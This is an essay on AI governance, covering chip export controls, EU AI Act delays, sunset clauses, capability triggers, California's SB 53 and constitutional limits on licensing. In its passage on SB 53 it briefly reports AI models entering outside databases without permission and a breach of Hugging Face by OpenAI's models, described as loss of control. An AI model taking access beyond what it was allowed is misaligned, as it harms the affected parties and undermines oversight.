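By May 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, officials were considering reviewing new models before release. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026), Loesel, a policy analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, called this plan "arguably more intrusive" than the Biden order Trump had revoked. Loesel wanted companies to keep sharing their models voluntarily with the Commerce Department's testing centre, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done since 2024. That testing had continued after Trump revoked the order.

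Loesel also describes a control that only tightened. In 2022, China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it extended registration and security assessments to public chatbots. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology, which turned the registry into a licensing system. This is a good example of a slippery slope, although the Chinese government already censored the internet and faces no elections or independent courts. In the United States, the controls ended and then returned under the same president, once he became worried about a particular danger.

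### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last week, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups of countries and would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. According to the BIS notice in the official record, the rule also restricted the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. Open-weight models were exempt.

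The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with the AI diffusion rule. On 13 May the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a law firm's analysis. Chip companies and allied governments had protested against it. The Commerce Department said it did not want to damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions.

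The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies could not be sure which parts still applied during that time, because some of the rule had only restated older guidance. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by letter in June 2026, the written control on model weights was still in the regulations but was not being enforced.

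The department formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights, on 19 November 2026. But the same document, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), added new controls. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. They also need one for any destination if they know that a data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

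Before the new rule, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. The rule narrows but does not abolish BIS's 2009 exemption for computing over the internet, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The department also kept some of Biden's additions, including the worldwide reach of a rule that lets the United States control chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster sees a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts".

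### Chips for China

Chip sales to China are the clearest example of controls being tightened and then loosened. The United States first restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, but in July it said it would grant the licences.

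In January 2026 the US government went further and let companies apply to sell the much stronger H200 chip to China, with officials deciding case by case. This followed a summit with China's president and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The chips also had to pass through the United States, where they were subject to a 25 per cent tariff.

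The permission came with the customer checks and laboratory tests that Scott Alexander compared with Plan A. His *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists another condition, that customers promise not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without telling the American government. He presents these as new controls, while the news reports describe a loosening. Both are right, because the government replaced a near-total ban with permission that depends on detailed supervision. An exporter has more freedom than in 2025, but officials know much more about its customers.

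American approval of H200 sales to China led to little trade. Officials cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, and The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve them faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But the Chinese government wanted its companies to buy domestic chips and let in few of Nvidia's. The US is thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). AsiaOne reported that by November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong and Nvidia had stopped shipping more. A government can lift a control without bringing back the market, as American satellite companies found after foreign customers had learned to do without them.

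Huang resigned in a scandal in November 2026, and the new rule on data centres was the government's first policy response, according to *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as BIS (2026) acknowledged in its press release. Congress may go further. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress had not passed it by 5 December.

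A broader control on Chinese companies is on hold. On 30 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own. It suspended this "Affiliates Rule" for a year on 10 November, as part of a trade truce with China. It has since extended the suspension, but only to 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

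### Delays to the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2026 the EU postponed these duties before they took effect. Those for stand-alone systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives missing technical standards as one reason. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards.

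The same law added bans, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The duties on general-purpose models, which cover frontier AI, have applied since August 2025 and were not postponed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a critic of overregulation, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. That fairly describes the changes to the high-risk duties, which companies still have to prepare for, although a further delay is now easier to imagine.

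### The cases together

| Control | Began | Loosened | Time in force | Who acted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption as a munition | Early Cold War | 1996 and 2000 | Over 40 years | President | Mostly free; some reporting |
| Satellites as munitions | 1999 | 2014 | 15 years 8 months | Congress, then the president | Still free, except to China and a few others |
| 1996 limit on computers | 1996 | 1999 | 3½ years | President | Replaced by higher limits and new measures |
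| Export law based on an emergency | 2001 | Never | n/a | Congress made it permanent in 2018 | In force |
| Patent secrecy orders | 1951 | Never | n/a | n/a | In force |
| Biden's AI order | October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months | New president | Revoked; a partly similar framework since 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months, unenforced | New president | Mostly removed; new licences in five countries |
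| Licence for the H20 | April 2025 | July 2025 | 3 months | Same president | Licences available |
| Ban on stronger chips for China | October 2022 | January 2026 | 39 months | New president | H200 case by case; Blackwell still blocked |
| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | November 2025 | 6 weeks | Same president | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| EU high-risk duties | Due August 2026 | 2026 | Never applied | EU legislature | Due December 2027 and August 2028 |

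Executive rules on AI have ended much sooner than statutes. The five American ones in the table lasted a median of four months, and the June 2026 control on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. The difference is probably not a coincidence. By the late 2000s the industry, several allies and much of the government wanted to loosen the satellite rules, but these were set by statute, so the president had to wait for Congress. If Congress bans Blackwell sales by statute, a future president who wants to allow them before the ban ends will also need Congress to act.

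How quickly a rule is undone depends on more than its form, though. Presidents could have lifted export controls on encryption at any time but took decades to do so, mostly because few civilians wanted encryption before the 1990s. Legislatures can also move quickly to change duties that haven't started yet, as the EU did. Congress has a regular opportunity to change export law because it passes a defence bill every year. It has used that bill to restrict satellite exports, to loosen those restrictions and to make the 2018 Act permanent. Members who would never vote for a separate bill on satellites will accept satellite provisions in a bill that also funds soldiers' pay.

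Having a large exporting industry seems to help get controls loosened. Software, computer and chip companies all won relief, while inventors under secrecy orders did not. But satellite makers lobbied for years without success, so money isn't enough when Congress has taken away the president's power to loosen the controls. Lobbying can also backfire if the company leading it is disgraced. The satellite rules of 1999 and the data-centre rule of November 2026 each followed a scandal involving an American exporter and China.

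When a product is available abroad, officials have a good argument for loosening controls on it, because a control that customers can easily get around hurts exporters without protecting anyone. That argument succeeded for encryption, but foreign competition isn't always enough. Congress kept American satellites restricted for fifteen years while foreign ones were available. Controls have also been loosened without strong foreign competition, as when the government allowed exports of the H200 chip while China's own chips were still weaker.

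These conditions suit some AI controls better than others. A chip rule costs large exporters money on every blocked sale, so they will fight it. A control on closed model weights costs most frontier companies little, because they sell access to their models and don't want to hand over the weights. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights probably disappeared because it was part of a package that chip companies and allies disliked, and officials could bring it back with less opposition.

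### Higgs's ratchet

The best-known version of the ratchet argument is in the economist Robert Higgs's 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan*. Higgs argued that in a war or depression, the public demands action and the government takes on new powers. When the crisis ends, the government gives up many of these powers but not all, because new agencies and their beneficiaries defend what they have, courts have approved the powers, and people have grown used to them. The government therefore enters the next crisis with more power than it had before the last one.

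American federal spending rose from about 10 per cent of national income in 1940 to over 40 per cent in 1944, and was back to about 11 per cent by 1948. The ratchet was small, since 95 per cent of the increase had gone. Higgs cared more about government powers than about spending, and powers are harder to count. In *War and State Making* (1989), the political scientists Karen Rasler and William Thompson found that world wars permanently raised government spending but smaller wars usually didn't. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that supporters of the legal version of the ratchet idea had no convincing mechanism to explain why emergency powers would persist, and that American civil liberties had grown over a century full of emergencies.

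Export law after 2001 fits Higgs's account almost perfectly, because an emergency measure lasted until Congress made it permanent. The Diffusion Rule fits partly, because the government gave up most of the rule but kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips. Encryption is a clear exception, since controls that began in the Cold War mostly disappeared within about a decade of its end. Higgs is right that retreats are often incomplete, but his theory doesn't predict which controls will be removed. The interests of exporters and Congress explain more of that.

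### A biased sample

People remember the controls on encryption because the government gave in, while a control on machine tools that has stayed the same for forty years gets little attention. Suppose governments imposed a hundred controls, reversed twenty after an average of three years and kept the other eighty. Someone who studied only the reversals would conclude that controls last about three years, even though most were still in place.

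The AI cases are also biased toward short-lived controls. The first American controls on AI chips date from October 2022, so any that officials have already reversed must have lasted less than 50 months. It is too early to tell whether a control still in force will last for twenty years or end next spring. Most of the American reversals come from a single administration that makes and drops rules unusually quickly, so they may reflect its habits more than anything about AI.

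Fast rollbacks can also hurt the people who have to rely on them. In January 2025 the owner of a planned data centre in Malaysia learned that American chips would need a licence. The US government dropped the requirement in May, then imposed a different one in November 2026. A data centre takes years to build and pay for, so its owner gains little from a rollback that may last eighteen months. Slower rollbacks have lasted longer. Encryption has stayed mostly free of controls for nearly 27 years and satellites for twelve, perhaps because so many companies, customers and officials had agreed to the change beforehand.

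## Can controls on AI be written so that they can be undone?

Most of the rollbacks so far happened because a president or a legislature chose to act. Legislators can also write the end of a control into the law that creates it, or make the control so narrow that little needs removing later. American law already uses most of the methods for doing this, with mixed results.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then need a majority to keep the law, whereas opponents would otherwise need one to repeal it. The Hawley-Blumenthal testing programme, for example, would lapse after seven years.

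Surveillance law shows how expiry dates work in practice. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without individual warrants. This includes messages those foreigners exchange with Americans. Congress passed the section in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 the Senate voted 60–34 minutes before the deadline, according to California Insider's *Congress Grapples With Spy Law Renewal as Deadline Looms*. That renewal also widened the range of companies that must hand over data, so the deadline gave supporters of surveillance a chance to expand it.

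In April 2026, House leaders failed to pass either a five-year renewal or the 18-month one that President Trump wanted (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026), and Congress settled for an extension to 30 April. A second extension, which the House passed by 261 votes to 111, ran to 12 June (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). The House then left for a recess and the power lapsed (Michigan Public, *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, 2026).

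The agencies kept collecting anyway. A special court certifies the programme each year, and the Brennan Center explains that a certification stays valid until its expiry date, even if the statute has lapsed. The court had approved the latest certifications on 17 March, so collection can continue until March 2027. When Yahoo refused to comply during an earlier lapse in 2008, the court ordered it to do so, and Congress later strengthened the rule.

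In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law. By the middle of the month, lawmakers had not decided whether to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Privacy advocates complained that two senior Democrats were pushing for renewal before the newly elected members arrived, Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

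Sunset clauses have helped to narrow or end some federal powers and restrictions. The FBI cut its searches for Americans' data under Section 702 from about 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023, after criticism from the surveillance court and with a renewal vote approaching. The Patriot Act power behind the bulk collection of phone records lapsed for a day in 2015, and Congress brought it back without bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020, and Congress has not renewed it. The federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004, after ten years.

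An AI law with a sunset clause would need to end the orders and licences issued under it on the same date. Otherwise a regulator could renew them all a week before the law expired. Congress would also have to stop officials from continuing the controls under another statute, as presidents did with export controls after 2001.

### Thresholds that adjust by rule

A threshold can loosen without a new vote if the law sets it by formula. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics objected that falling prices would bring ever smaller companies under the law, so its sponsors added a second condition that the computing had cost at least $100 million. If computing gets 30 per cent cheaper each year, $100 million buys about six times as many operations after five years, so a model would need that much more computing to meet the second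 condition.

Legislators could instead set the threshold as a share of the largest known training run, for instance a tenth. If the largest run grew from 10^27 to 5 × 10^27 operations in a year, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, and the controls would automatically stop covering a model trained with 3 × 10^26. Each such change to the export limits on computers required a presidential announcement and a waiting period.

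Both formulas release a model from controls because it has become cheap or ordinary, which doesn't make it safe. A model that can help somebody make a pathogen can still do so after better models appear. The formulas also never end the regime itself, because some company always has the largest training run.

### Duties that begin with a capability

Under a capability trigger, strict duties start only once a model can do a specified dangerous task, such as breaking into a well-defended network without help. If no model ever can, the duties never begin and nobody has to repeal them, which appeals to anyone who wants to keep options open. Some AI companies already use capability triggers in their own safety policies, and the classified hacking benchmark in the June 2026 executive order is a government version.

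Basing duties on whether a test reveals a dangerous ability is difficult because the developer usually runs the tests. Suppose a test has a one-in-five chance of revealing such an ability, and the resulting duties would cost $200 million. Running the test would then cost the developer $40 million on average, plus the price of the test itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that such a trigger would give developers "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating their own models. They add that dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that experts disagree about which ones matter.

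The remedy is to require testing, preferably by outsiders. But that requirement is itself a control, and it would stay in force even if every model passed. A capability trigger can therefore postpone the stricter, more expensive duties only if a testing requirement is already in force. Legislators would also have to say what ends the strict duties. Those triggered by a model's hacking ability might lapse once defenders had patched the weaknesses that such models exploit, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for pathogens.

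### Definitions, deadlines and courts

A law that covers less gives officials less power and leaves less to undo. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, shows how easily a definition can cover too much. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to jobs, loans or insurance. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, it defined a "decision" so broadly that a small business might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the site's software decides who sees the ad. The FRONTIER Act's figures for deaths and dollars leave much less room for such a broad reading. But a later Congress can widen any definition, as Congress did with the companies covered by Section 702.

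Published criteria and deadlines deal with a different danger, that officials delay or refuse approval without explanation. A deadline helps only if the law specifies what happens when officials miss it. If a missed deadline counts as refusal, officials can block a model by doing nothing, but if it counts as approval, a dangerous model may get through because the agency had too few staff to review it in time.

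Deadlines can also lower the quality of decisions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the analysis. The concern is greater for AI, because a reviewer may have 30 days with the model, while a drug reviewer has years of trial data.

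Court review did help Anthropic against the Pentagon. A judge's preliminary injunction kept the sanctions tied to the "supply chain risk" label from taking effect, according to *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* by EFF, a digital-rights group that had supported the company in court. The law behind the label contains a bar on judicial review, but Lawfare argued that the bar might protect only the government's decision to withhold its reasons, and that Anthropic had several other ways into court. Anthropic negotiated over the June export controls instead of going to court. A right to sue is less useful to a company that earns most of a model's profit in the first few months after release, or that needs the same officials' goodwill for its next model.

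### Regulating the developer

Most AI bills apply once a model passes some threshold. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, would apply the law to large companies instead. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

They argue that nobody can define a model's training compute well enough for a statute. Should it include the computing used to produce artificial training data, or a training run that failed and restarted? If one model is used to find a more efficient design for the next, does the first model's compute count towards the second? Small models can also matter a great deal. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at programming in 2024, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

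Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company may guard a valuable training method badly or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It may also create a risk by connecting two of its models, one that acts capably by itself but lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker one that has the data.

This approach would be fairly easy to reverse. It would apply to perhaps five to ten American firms, and Congress could release some of them by changing one dollar figure. Customers and small developers would not have built their businesses around it. But a dollar figure becomes outdated as budgets grow. A company that spends $200 million today and raises its budget by half each year will pass $1 billion in four years. Still, legislators can follow company budgets more easily than they can follow training methods.

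A regime that covers few companies can still be strict. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the duties could range from simple disclosure to the kind of oversight that nuclear plants face, and they don't choose between them. They expect little trouble from companies that split themselves up to stay below the limit, since banking regulators already treat firms under common control as one. They worry more that dangerous abilities will spread to developers well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to this, and that strict rules on possessing models would threaten personal liberty.

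### Safety plans and private auditors

Ball developed the idea in June 2026 in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was about to join OpenAI, which his proposal would regulate. Frontier companies already publish frameworks describing how they will test for and guard against severe risks. Ball would make publishing these frameworks a federal duty and have independent experts audit whether companies follow them, including when companies use AI to build better AI. The government would license the auditors. He thinks private auditors can pay higher salaries than a government agency and buy computing power faster, and that foreign governments may trust them more.

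Congress could require the audits, or reward companies that pass them with government contracts or some protection from lawsuits. Ball accepts that auditors would at first check companies against standards the companies wrote themselves. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write better ones, and that auditors working inside the companies would learn how. A bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, contains a plan close to his.

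The plan gives officials no power to refuse a release, so it leaves less for a future government to abuse or repeal. But Ball also expects insurers and large companies to avoid uncertified developers. If they did, a certificate could become as necessary as a licence, and insurers could still require one after the law was repealed. Ball told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that he is motivated by a fear that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic", but certification by private bodies could do that too.

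### The state transparency laws

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's emergency office and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation but can't stop them from releasing a model. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar, and OpenAI wants Congress to turn the three into federal law. Khan reports this idea under the name "reverse federalism".

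*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) looks back at SB 53 after a year and calls it a critical first step, because it obliges companies to supply evidence that later laws can use. During that year some hypothetical dangers became documented incidents, such as models finding unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort the incident reports. The paper also urges the state to strengthen independent testing and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

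Incident reporting is SB 53's clearest weakness so far. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the legal research institute LawAI, warns that state laws may be ill-equipped for events like the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the breach did not. This narrow wording keeps officials from demanding too much, but it also lets companies avoid reporting the events that legislators most wanted to hear about.

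The first year shows that a state can impose such duties without driving frontier companies away. It is too early to tell whether the published frameworks have changed what companies do.

| Model | What officials could do to a company | What might outlast repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Refuse or revoke permission to release | Incumbents' lead over firms that were shut out |
| Certified private audits | Withdraw an auditor's licence | Certificates that insurers and customers demand |
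| Transparency law | Fine it for missing or false reports | Published documents |
| Voluntary commitment | Nothing directly | Informal pressure to take part |

The last row includes a recent example, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House and several leading companies released in October 2026 and which is meant to lead to a standard for self-regulation. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a largely positive step that leaves other questions open. Such a promise could be undone without a repeal, but no one can enforce it.

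### What the Constitution allows

Some nuclear-style controls might not last long enough to need repealing. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examined two of them, government approval for AI models and secrecy for AI research. They work for AI safety organisations and favour both policies, so the problems they find are worth taking seriously.

The first legal limit on AI controls is free speech law. A prior restraint is a government order that stops somebody from publishing, rather than punishing them afterwards, and American courts presume that it is unconstitutional. The Nixon administration failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971 because it could not prove that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher think that a law making AI research secret from the moment it is created would have to meet the same test each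 time the government enforced it against a researcher. In the hydrogen-bomb case of 1979, a judge could rely on what such bombs had already done. A paper on a better training method might contribute to a disaster years later, but that harm would be far from immediate.

Licensing is easier to defend, because a licence regulates release without banning it outright. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing law would need four safeguards:

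- clear standards for approval and refusal
- prompt decisions
- access to the courts
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The last of these conflicts with nuclear licensing, in which the applicant must prove that its plant is safe. AI researchers borrowed "affirmative safety" from this approach. It could therefore fail in court unless judges decided that releasing a model is not speech, or that the rules apply regardless of the content of the model's output.

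Courts might well decide that. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, and text that people produce with a model. They expect it not to protect the weights, which instruct a machine and which no human can read as an argument. A rule that tests whether a model reveals how to make a pathogen depends on content, so a judge might require it to be narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. The government has a good chance of meeting that standard for biological weapons, because the Supreme Court has accepted limits on speech that might help terrorists. It has a weaker case for more speculative dangers, such as loss of control. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or the output of a language model is speech.

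Agencies also need authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency must point to clear authorisation before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing law lets an agency approve frontier models in general. The Commerce Department's June letter relied on export law, but the department withdrew the letter before any court decided whether that law was enough.

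Even with a new statute, an agency would be slow. White House review of a draft rule can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days or more, and review of the final rule another 90. If the agency wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions, the approval steps add up to 208 days before a final 60-day review. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from much of this. The regulator could then drop an outdated rule quickly, but it could also impose a bad one just as fast, without public comment to expose the mistake.

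Of the nuclear instruments, secrecy for research is by far the most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. Requiring approval to publish weights comes next, since publishing is closer to speech than selling access to a service is. Chip controls face fewer First Amendment problems because hardware isn't speech, and compulsory insurance probably faces fewer still. Courts have also limited lighter forms of regulation. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report on how they moderate content, because the law compelled speech. That year another appeals court stopped FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before a government agency had reviewed the decision. Ball's auditors could face the same objection if losing a certificate put a company out of business.

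### Limits on the government

Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, want the law to restrain officials as well as companies. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) dislikes the FDA's approval system and thinks a similar one for AI would invite political favouritism. But he considers the White House's informal vetting in 2026 worse, because the FDA must decide on technical grounds and within limits set by Congress, while the White House had no comparable constraints.

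Londoño wants a statute that applies only to significant risks and requires public reasons for each restriction, a chance for scientists and companies to criticise it, and a right of appeal. In October, in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, he called such limits on government as urgent as limits on the companies, because the power to punish a developer also threatens what its models may express. His colleague Kevin Frazier warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that fear of an AI catastrophe could make officials comfortable with emergency powers before any emergency has occurred.

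These limits address the fear of abuse better than a sunset clause does, because they protect companies as soon as the law takes effect. They are also useful to supporters of licensing, since the safeguards Londoño asks for resemble those a licensing law may need to survive in court. But they can't stop officials from using another statute, as the Pentagon and the Commerce Department did. To prevent that, Congress would have to make its AI law the only one under which the government may hold back a model for safety reasons, and no president is likely to welcome that.

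### The price of an easy exit

A control that is easy to remove is also easy to lobby away. The review period in the June order fell from 90 days to 30 after industry representatives complained. Companies will turn up for every renewal vote and threshold review, while most of the people a safety rule protects won't know a vote is taking place. State laws face an extra risk because Congress can override them. One failed federal proposal would have removed nearly all state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing", according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*.

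A useful control may also lapse by accident. Suppose each renewal vote has an 80 per cent chance of passing. A law with a two-year sunset must win five votes to outlast its tenth year, so it has a 33 per cent chance of doing so. A law with a five-year sunset needs only two votes and has a 64 per cent chance. Congress might renew good laws more reliably than bad ones, but it let Section 702 lapse even though the president and the intelligence agencies wanted to keep it. The certifications prevented a gap in collection. An AI testing law without a similar safeguard would leave the government with no power over a model that arrived the week after it lapsed, but a law with one would take longer to end.

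Other countries may not trust a limit that the United States can drop at will. If the United States asked China to cap its training runs in return for an American cap, Chinese officials would want to know how long the American cap would last. They could point to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which Trump abandoned in 2018 without needing a vote in Congress. Abrupt rule changes also worry friendly governments. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned after the June controls that foreign customers who saw American AI as unreliable might turn to Chinese open-weight models as a back-up.

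Nuclear diplomats accepted less reversibility for this reason. American nuclear cooperation agreements require permanent inspection of whatever the partner received. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It still lets a country leave on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. An AI agreement could likewise last indefinitely but allow either side to leave if the other cheated. Each government would then have to trust its inspectors to notice cheating in time, which is harder to do with training runs than with uranium.
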